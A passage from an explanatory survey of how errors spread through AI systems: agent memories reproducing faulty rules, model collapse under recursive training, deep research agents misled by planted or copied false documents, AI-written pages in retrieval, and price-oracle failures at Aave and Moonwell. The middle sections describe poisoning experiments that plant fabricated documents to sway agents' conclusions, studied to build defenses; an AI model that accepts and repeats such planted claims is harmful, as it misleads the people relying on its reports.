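The rule enters the agent's context and influences its actions. The agent records those actions and later infers new rules from the records. Because the old mistake shaped the records, a new rule may repeat it even if the old rule is no longer in memory. This is called error reproduction, and the workshop's purchase log is an example.

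Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a method, Anti-Persistence, that keeps the raw records and discards the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It either uses them directly or has the model turn them into temporary guidance: a pattern of actions that worked, a plan, or a warning drawn from failures. A small program chooses among these four options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, the agent deletes the guidance and stores only what it did and whether it succeeded.

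The researchers compared this method with three ordinary kinds of memory, using three models and three simulated environments: ALFWorld, the WebShop store, and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of practice tasks and then attempted new tasks.

| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | Average of all nine combinations |
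| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw records | 84.4% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Inferred rules | 84.7% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 81.9% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 96.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did better than stored rules alone in all nine combinations. On ScienceWorld with Gemma, it scored 2.2 points lower than the memory that kept both records and rules, but its results there varied so much between runs that the gap may be due to chance.

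Most of the gap on ALFWorld, 96.0% against 84.7%, must come from differences between the two methods other than storing rules. A closer comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance after the task. Keeping it lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on ALFWorld from 96.0% to 92.7%. The weaker Llama-4-Scout fell much further, from 54.7% to 26.7%.

These results show that stored rules can hurt an agent, but they do not show that old errors return in new rules. To check this, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou traced which rules had been in the context when the agent produced the records from which each new rule was derived. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 percentage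 points.

The paper acknowledges that this evidence is only correlational. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make those rules and their descendants look harmful. The paper also gives no counts for the groups it compares.

Some experimental evidence supports the first link in the cycle, from rule to action. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 40% with correct skills in its memory, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and none was only about one task. The experiment did not continue long enough to show whether the agent would write the wrong skills again.

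Screening the rules gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the agent stored it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Discarding every rule doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent can infer the same mistake again from the raw records. Repairing a faulty memory therefore requires finding both the error and the records it influenced.

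### Model collapse

An agent's owner can open its memory and delete a faulty entry, but a model that has learned from faulty text has no such entry to delete. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where AI-written pages are now common, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process, over many generations of models, in which the data that one generation produces pollute the training set of the next. In the early stage, models lose rare cases. In the late stage, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. This loss of variety is a different problem from the survival of a single false statement, such as one about a cancelled delivery.

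Rare cases disappear first because a limited sample can miss them. Suppose one in 1,000 business messages uses a decimal comma in its prices. A set of 500 messages has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none of these. A model that learns the format of prices only from that set will not produce the comma, so the next set, generated by that model, will lack it too.

A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows the same loss in a form that is easy to calculate. It has a mean μ, which gives its center, and a variance σ², which measures its spread. The simplest version of the loop works like this:

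1. Draw n samples from the current curve.
2. Use their average, m, as the mean of the next curve.
3. Use their average squared distance from m as its variance. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the samples most probable.
4. Discard the samples and repeat the procedure with the new curve.

The estimate in the third step is too small on average. The squared distances from the samples to the true mean μ add up to nσ² on average. The squared distances to m add up to less, because m lies at the center of these particular samples. The difference is n(m − μ)². Since the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n, this difference is σ² on average, which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives the expected variance of the next curve:

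σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derive the same factor, 1 − 1/n, for the first fit. Each later round multiplies the expected variance by this factor again, so after t rounds it is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t. With 100 samples per round, the first round removes only 1% of the variance, but 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

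Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but it does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a one-dimensional curve. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but one round of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the variance. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks toward zero in almost every run, while a few very large values keep the average from falling.

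Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and so on. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and sometimes wrote sequences that the first generation would never have produced. When every round included a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

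### Keeping the original data

The Gaussian's shrinkage depends on discarding the old data each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because new text is added to the web without replacing what was already there. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories. In one series of models, each generation's output replaced the previous training data, while in the other it was added to the original stories and all earlier output.

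The models predicted the original stories less and less well with replacement, but did as well as the first generation or better with accumulation. Performance still fell, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with purely generated sets as large as the accumulated ones, so the larger amount of data did not explain the difference.

For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that the error stays bounded if new data are added to the old. Each new generation then makes up a smaller share of the training set, and the error contributed by the i-th generation shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If new data replace the old instead, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit.

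Even a bounded error can mean a real loss of quality. In a test on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The two 2024 papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping some original data greatly reduced the damage.

In a November 2026 paper, Turgeman and Tirer quantified the difference for the Gaussian. If all data accumulate, the expected fraction of variance lost never exceeds 2/n, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, at least 98% of the variance remains on average, even if all data added later are synthetic.

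They also consider a training set that receives some fresh real data in every round, mixed with generated data that nobody can tell apart from it. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimates to the true values. But progress slows when more than half of each new batch is synthetic, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero.

Other recent work is less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small, fixed share of human data is not enough, and that more is needed than earlier research implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) covers both a proof that 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows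 and the reply that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic training setups. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies assume about the model and the data, and in whether they define "collapse" as any lasting loss or only as an error that grows without limit.

### Filtering synthetic data

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews several ways to select or correct synthetic data before training a model on it. People can choose the best samples, as can a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people would like them. A separate verifier can admit only samples that pass a quality test, and expert rules can correct samples. According to the theoretical work in this review, selection by preference can prevent collapse, but it also steers the model toward whatever the selectors prefer.

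The result depends on the filter, as it did when a language model selected which memories to delete. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a perfect verifier could keep repeated training stable, but one that has only a small, local set of real data can worsen the loss of variety by rejecting good samples that differ from that data. For example, a clinic that checks synthetic patient records against those of its few hundred patients might reject accurate records of diseases that none of them has had.

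## Errors taken from the web

A false claim on the web can reach an agent as soon as the agent's search finds the page, but it can reach a new model only through training. The workshop's agent relied on a part number in last year's catalog, so the bearings it ordered didn't fit. Most research on such errors is about deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations.

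### From query to conclusion

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes these agents as having two main tools. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. A claim passes through six steps before it becomes part of the agent's conclusion:

1. The agent writes a query. If the workshop's agent searches for a bearing by its old part number, it will mostly find pages that still use that number.
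2. A search engine ranks the pages by how well they match the query. A page can match well and still be false or out of date.
3. The agent selects results to open and decides when to stop. A snippet may leave out the date, or a notice that the product has changed.
4. The agent extracts a value. Tables are easy to misread once software has turned them into plain text. If the conversion drops an empty cell, the rest of the row moves one column to the left, and the price for 100 bearings may end up under the heading for 10.
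5. The agent compares pages. Three pages with the same figure look like confirmation even if two of them copied the third.
6. The agent combines what it has read. It may leave out a condition, such as a minimum order, or add a claim that none of the pages support.

An error at one step also affects the others. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early page that supports one side can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more pages that agree, and stop before it finds any that disagree. Every citation in the report may be accurate even though the pages are a one-sided sample. To measure this effect, the researchers had two open models search for studies on 200 questions from systematic reviews. The available studies stayed the same, but the list began with either the supporting or the opposing ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average verdict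 of the studies the agents read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

Citations also do not show everything an answer is based on. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced 14% to 53% of all claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. Claims that none of the pages supported scored lowest for factual accuracy, and these may have come from the model's training.

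### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose two web pages each give a wrong price 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, so the second page is a useful check. If the second page copies the first, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and checking the second doesn't help. Errors that several sources share are called correlated errors.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) separates independent sources from repeated ones by tracing each source's support for a claim back to its origin, or "evidence root". Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root and count as one source, while two reporters who gathered facts separately at the same event count as two.

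In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how agents handle copies of a false claim. The questions required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers added up to eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection the agents searched, and left the passage with the correct answer in it. One false passage overturned 29% to 48% of the answers the agents had got right, and eight overturned 58% to 66%. The agents ran on small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the smallest.

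The table covers one of these models and two versions of it that Yang and colleagues trained further. It shows that the copies worked mainly by keeping the original passage out of the agent's view:

| | One false passage | Eight false passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent retrieved the original passage | 53–72% | 20–31% |
| Agent switched to the false answer after retrieving the original | 27–39% | 25–34% |
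| Agent switched to the false answer without retrieving the original | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Each search returned only three passages, so the copies could fill the whole list. An agent called Search-R1 also stopped searching sooner when there were copies, averaging 2.5 searches per question with none and 1.9 with eight, whether the copies were true or false. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews a related experiment in which fabricated pages that appeared to confirm one another made agents worse at recognizing suspicious evidence.

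Training can make an agent more likely to settle for what it has found. When Yang and colleagues removed the correct passage altogether, the right response was to decline to answer. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 47% of cases before reinforcement learning on correct answers, and in 3% to 14% afterward. This training gave a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing could only help. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is above zero only if

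p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Yang and colleagues trained new agents with a reward of this kind and with examples of searches that continue past the copies. Eight false passages then overturned 29% to 31% of these agents' correct answers.

### How readily agents accept a false document

A false claim can also mislead an agent without any copies. In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often this happens on 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark. They built the misleading documents as follows:

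1. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote a false conclusion for each task. One of them credited the chemistry program Gaussian with an invented feature that improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted.
2. The same model wrote documents in support of each conclusion. They imitated a research paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post, and named a publisher of high, medium or low authority. With five publishers at each level, this gave 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all.
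3. Five models with web search checked each document. If any of them judged it real, the researchers had it rewritten and checked again.
4. The researchers removed poor documents by hand, which left 5,933. They also confirmed from authoritative sources that all 100 conclusions were false.

They added these documents to the agents' search results without publishing them online. The documents contained no commands, so this was not prompt injection.

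Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, giving it the documents as local files because they could not alter its search results. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own.

Without a misleading document, none of the open systems' reports did so. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. The effect of the document's presentation was as follows:

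| Publisher and style (up to three documents) | Open systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The form of a research paper was therefore persuasive even when the publisher had little standing, at least for the open systems. Position in the search results hardly mattered, as the open systems adopted the conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents came first and in 64.5% when they came last.

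Additional false documents also had little effect on the open systems, whose rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. Gemini's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then leveled off. These results seem to conflict with the strong effect of copies in *EchoSpec*, probably because the open systems saw ten results per search instead of three, so a few false documents could not crowd out the others.

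The timing of the false documents mattered most. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during the research, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before writing. An agent that sees a false claim early still has a chance to find evidence against it.

An agent can have a low adoption rate because it retrieves few false documents, even if it is poor at rejecting false claims. The rate is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieves a false document, multiplied by the share of those in which it accepts the document's conclusion. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 55% in WebThinker (0.72 × 0.764) and 76% in DeerFlow (0.94 × 0.809), mostly because WebThinker retrieved false documents less often.

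### A wrong summary beside correct records

Some of these false conclusions were about things that don't exist, and an agent may find no page that contradicts them. *DRNoise* (2026), also from July, tests what happens when the agent can find evidence against a false claim.

Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records that lead to the same correct answer, although no single record states it. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to match supplier codes to names, check when certificates expired and compare planned with actual arrival times. The researchers then add one document, here a trade magazine's review that names the wrong supplier, and keep all the correct records available.

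| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The damage also occurred in another agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

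The agents often failed to check the summary against the records behind it. In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false document, its searches returned both that document and at least one correct record. But the agent searched an average of 4.5 times, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. A partial set can be misleading, because three on-time deliveries don't rule out a fourth that came late.

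GPT-5.4 could work out the answers when the researchers put all the records in its context. It solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. In the search version, it went from solving 12 tasks to solving 63 when the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer. Much of the false document's effect therefore came from its being the only document that answered the question directly.

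*DRNoise* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose that an agent needs m more searches to disprove a claim, and that before each one it stops with probability s and accepts the claim. If it always rejects the claim once it has the proof, its chance of giving the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of four searches, the chance that it stops before completing all four is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. The same agent could score perfectly when no page offers a ready answer. Allowing it more searches would not help, because it stops before using them.

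Stopping early does not explain every failure. In another supplier task, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong company, Rook Machining, even though it had retrieved records that identified the right one. The records also showed that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, and the search returned the record of that late shipment twice.

### Recognizing a false document and still using it

Five models screened Zhu and colleagues' documents and classified every one as misleading. Three of these models later ran the open research agents and often accepted the false conclusions.

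A screening model received one document and had to decide whether its claims were real. A research agent had to answer a broader question from many documents, and the standard procedure did not require it to judge each one. In the WebThinker runs that the researchers inspected, the agent had stored misleading evidence early and reused it when writing the report. By then the claim was part of the agent's own notes, like the workshop's record of a cancelled delivery. However, the result does not show that models can recognize false documents in general, because the researchers kept only documents that all five models had recognized as false.

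Verification reduces these errors, but many remain. Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses in DeerFlow, where between 60% and 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. When they told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it, the rate fell to between 37% and 57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the rate fell to between 20% and 58%.

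With both defenses together, rates ranged from 15% to 62%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination was worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as support.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference in *DRNoise*. With the false document present, general advice to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12 to 28 of the 100 tasks. Telling it that some summaries state answers directly, and that it should check these against individual records, raised it to 67. But a developer usually cannot describe the trap in advance, as this instruction does.

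*DeepRewind* (2026) lets an agent retract conclusions it accepted too early. In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, this raised the agent's rate of resisting planted claims by an average of 29.5 percentage points.

### AI-written pages as evidence

Agents also write some of the pages that other agents read. If an agent publishes a buying guide with the wrong axle size for a bearing, other agents can cite the guide once a search engine lists it. Unlike model collapse, this kind of spread requires no new training. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, drew on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI had generated with AI and that already had a reputation for inaccuracies.

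AI now writes about half of new online articles. The marketing agency Graphite analyzed 55,400 English-language pages, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The share of articles written mainly by AI reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. These figures depend on software that detects AI-written text, and many articles mix human and AI writing.

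How often agents read these pages depends partly on whether search systems favor them. Many systems use a retriever, a model that scores how well a passage matches a query. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favored the AI-written versions in almost every test. The other eight gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of these eight on such examples, all three shifted toward AI-written text.

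Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same effect of training, but the two studies differ on its cause. Huang and colleagues observed that the passages marked as relevant in a standard training set are more fluent than the rest, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, which favors AI-written text. They measured fluency partly by how predictable the text was to a language model. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks and found that it indicated relevance little better than chance. In Huang and colleagues' data, predictability also correlated only very weakly with ranking, so other features of the text probably matter too.

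Other search methods don't always share this preference for AI-written text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search favored human-written pages when people wrote the queries, but its preference weakened or reversed when a language model wrote them, as it does in an agent. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no strong preference for AI-written text when it judged the relevance of passages.

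In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a growing share of AI-written pages on the web. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google, then added up to 20 pages that a small model, GPT-5-nano, had written by combining the originals and adding search keywords. When AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the answers stayed close to 70%.

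Accuracy did not fall because the AI-written pages were correct more often than the originals, 67% of the time compared with 52%. But the AI-written pages all drew on the same ten originals, so they added no new evidence. An agent that found eight of them in agreement might be seeing one original page's mistake repeated eight times.

Yu and colleagues also tested AI-written pages with deliberately false details. A ranker based on a language model kept almost all of these pages out of the top ten results, but with a standard keyword method they made up 19% of the top ten. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them, and accuracy with the keyword method fell only from 68% to 66%. The research agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests did much worse. Their tasks were longer, and the false documents all supported one carefully prepared conclusion.

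Live search engines show fewer AI-written pages than these simulations might suggest. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14% of the articles in those results and only 7% of those in first place. It had written 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Google's results include older articles, so the 14% is not directly comparable with the 50% for new ones. However, AI-written articles also ranked lower than human-written ones for the same search terms, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the tests of trained retrievers.

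In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, about 16% appeared to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites known for AI-written content. ChatGPT's share was lower than in Graphite's study, possibly because the two studies used different questions and detectors, and because Graphite counted only articles and lists.

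About 97% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, and the services cited most websites only once or twice. Blocking a short list of sites would therefore remove few of these pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not measure how many of the pages were wrong.

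## Errors supplied by oracles and data feeds

Unlike a web page, a data feed usually delivers only a number, and the program that receives it may act within seconds. The best-documented feed errors come from blockchain lending, where prices and payments remain on public record.

### Why a smart contract needs an oracle

Smart contracts are programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain. Many computers run the same contract, and all must reach the same result. If each looked up an exchange rate on the web, they could get different answers a second apart and disagree about who owes what. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) calls the resulting need for a trusted supplier of outside facts the oracle problem.

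A typical price feed works in five steps:

1. A source, such as a currency exchange, publishes a price.
2. Several reporters, usually companies that run their own computers, read the price.
3. The feed combines their reports into one number, often the median, which is the middle value when the reports are in order.
4. The feed writes this number to the blockchain.
5. Smart contracts read the number and act on it, for example by selling a borrower's collateral.

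Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate* page lists the feed's reporters and has a field for the minimum number of responses. Under the listed settings, the feed publishes a new value when the rate changes by 0.5% or when a set time, called the heartbeat, has passed.

### What a median can correct

Suppose seven reporters supply the workshop's exchange rate, and three of them mistakenly send euros per dollar instead of dollars per euro. The reports, from lowest to highest, are 0.91, 0.91, 0.91, 1.09, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11. The median is 1.09, which is close to the true rate, while the average is 1.02.

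Taking the median works whenever fewer than half of the reports are wrong. With 2f + 1 reports, of which at most f are wrong, at least f + 1 are correct. At most f reports can lie on either side of the median, so the correct ones cannot all be above it or all below it. The median therefore always falls within the range of the correct reports.

But if the exchange that all seven reporters read switches the two currencies, every report is 0.91 and so is the median. Adding reporters doesn't help, and because they all agree, nothing looks wrong. If each reporter independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, at least four of the seven are wrong at once only about 0.02% of the time. But if their shared source is wrong 1% of the time, the feed is wrong at least 1% of the time.

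### Proof of origin

A reporter can sign its value with a secret key, so that anyone can check that the value came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. Secure hardware can also prove which program produced the value, even if the machine's owner is untrustworthy. Neither proves that the value is correct. If an exchange publishes a price of 0.91 by mistake, an honest reporter running the right program will sign it, and the signature will be valid.

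Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account of several oracle failures, describes how attackers took $10 million from a lending pool in February 2026 by manipulating the price in a market with less than $1 of trading per hour. The oracle reported that market's price accurately, but the price was almost useless as a measure of the asset's value.

### How a safeguard on Aave misfired

Aave is a lending service made of smart contracts. A borrower deposits one asset as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral is worth too little relative to the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth that amount plus a bonus. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it.

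On March 10, 2026, the lending platform Aave undervalued wstETH, a token that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Each token is worth more ether as the rewards accumulate, and that day the rate was about 1.2288 ether per token. Aave used a safeguard called CAPO to cap the rate, because an artificial jump could let borrowers take out more than their collateral was worth.

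*Post-Mortem*, the official report by Aave's risk contractor Chaos Labs, explains that CAPO calculates the cap from a past rate (the snapshot ratio), the time it belongs to (the snapshot timestamp) and a maximum growth rate:

cap = snapshot ratio + permitted growth per second × seconds since the snapshot

If the live rate is higher than the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. The ratio and the timestamp must therefore match. That morning an automated update separated them:

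1. Chaos Labs' program found that the rate seven days earlier had been about 1.2282. It aimed to store that ratio with a timestamp seven days old.
2. The ratio already stored was only 1.1572, and the contract let it rise by at most 3% every three days. The highest ratio it would accept was 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.
3. The update stored 1.1919, but with the timestamp from seven days earlier, which had no such limit.
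4. The contract added seven days of permitted growth to 1.1919, which gave a cap of 1.1939.
5. The live rate was above this cap, so Aave valued wstETH at 1.1939 ether, about 2.85% too low.

The cap rose by only about 0.0020 in seven days. For the cap to reach the true rate at that pace, the timestamp on the ratio of 1.1919 would have had to be about 18 weeks old.

According to Rekt, the update took effect one block (about 12 seconds) after Chaos Labs' system submitted it, with no manual review. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an analysis by another of Aave's risk contractors, reports 47 liquidations in the next two minutes. The price stayed wrong for four hours and eight minutes.

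The liquidations affected 34 accounts and 10,938 wstETH. *Post-Mortem* puts their volume at $26 million. According to LlamaRisk, liquidators repaid $26.6 million of debt and took collateral worth about $27.6 million. The borrowers lost much less than these sums, because each liquidation also reduced a debt. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, proposed refunding about 512 ether, or roughly $1 million. Aave's lenders lost nothing, since the collateral covered the loans.

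### A sound loan at the wrong rate

An invented loan shows how an error of less than 3% could do this. A borrower deposits 100 wstETH and owes 115 ether. Suppose that Aave counts 95% of the collateral's value toward the debt. It then calculates a health factor, and bots can liquidate the loan if this is below 1:

health factor = 0.95 × value of collateral / debt

| | True rate | Capped rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
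| Ether per wstETH | 1.2288 | 1.1939 |
| Value of 100 wstETH, in ether | 122.88 | 119.39 |
| 95% of that value | 116.74 | 113.42 |
| Health factor with a debt of 115 ether | 1.015 | 0.986 |

The loan is sound at the true rate, but the wrong rate allows bots to liquidate it. If a bot repays 50 ether of the debt, it receives 50 / 1.1939 = 41.88 wstETH plus a 1% bonus, or 42.30 wstETH in all. At the true rate these tokens are worth 51.98 ether, so the borrower loses almost 2 ether. About a quarter of the loss is the bonus, and the rest comes from pricing the collateral too low.

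Aave offered a mode that let people borrow more against assets whose prices normally move together, such as wstETH and ether. Many borrowers who used it had left little margin. The error exposed positions in this mode with a health factor below 1.0288, according to *Post-Mortem*.

### Why the update passed its checks

The faulty part of Aave was a safeguard against inflated prices, and the 3% limit was meant to stop anyone from raising the cap too quickly. The automatic updates were also partly a safety measure. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* had supported them beforehand because stale settings could leave the cap far above the real rate and make an attack more damaging.

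Aave calls the programs that apply such updates Risk Agents, but they are not language models. *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, a proposal that Chaos Labs developed with the software firm BGD Labs, describes them as small smart contracts. They can check that enough time has passed since the last update and that a new value lies within an allowed range. The new ratio was exactly at its limit, so it was acceptable. No check used the ratio and timestamp together to see whether the resulting cap was above the live rate.

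The two risk contractors disagreed about the cause. Chaos Labs' official report attributed the error to a configuration problem on the blockchain and found no flaw in the design of the program that calculated the update. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply in the same forum thread, pointed out that the program should have allowed for the 3% limit, which was a known, fixed property of the contract. LlamaRisk added that this was the program's first update and that testing it on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error.

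In a follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update and described a mismatch between its program and the contract. It said the stored ratio had not been updated for more than a year, and its tests had not covered that case. It plans to change the program so that when the limit holds the ratio back, the program calculates a matching timestamp. This fix supports LlamaRisk's account because it changes the program and leaves the limit as it is.

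There may also have been a warning. Rekt cites a report that the program had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before it was connected to Aave. The official report doesn't mention this.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell, another lending service, made a much larger pricing error on February 15, 2026. The token was cbETH, which represents locked-up ether held through the company Coinbase. A feed gave its value as about 1.12 ether. To convert this to dollars, Moonwell's software should have multiplied it by the price of ether, then about $1,960:

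1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200

A new configuration left out the multiplication by ETH's dollar price, so Moonwell priced cbETH at $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which quotes Moonwell's report, says liquidators took 1,096 cbETH. They repaid so little debt in return that Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans not covered by collateral.

The feed was right in this case. Every reporter could have sent 1.12 with a valid signature, and the median would have been 1.12. Moonwell's software assumed the wrong unit, as happened with the workshop's inverted exchange rate.

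The case drew attention because an AI model had helped write the change. The code's public record lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), itself an AI-generated summary, also says that Claude co-authored the faulty code. Rekt's *Moonwell* lists Claude's reported contributions: handling number types, preventing the same oracle from being installed twice, removing an unused component, and testing that a price is greater than zero. The list does not include the price formula, although the article later says that the AI made the error.

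It is unclear whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty setting. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, saying that senior developers could have made the same mistake. According to Rekt, the missing step was not flagged by Claude, by GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool that reviewed the change, or by the human reviewers, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's community approved the change. The test for a price above zero did not catch the error because the faulty price was $1.12. Protos quotes the developer Mikko Ohtamaa as saying that an automated test for plausible prices would have caught the error, whoever had written the code.

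### Language models as oracles

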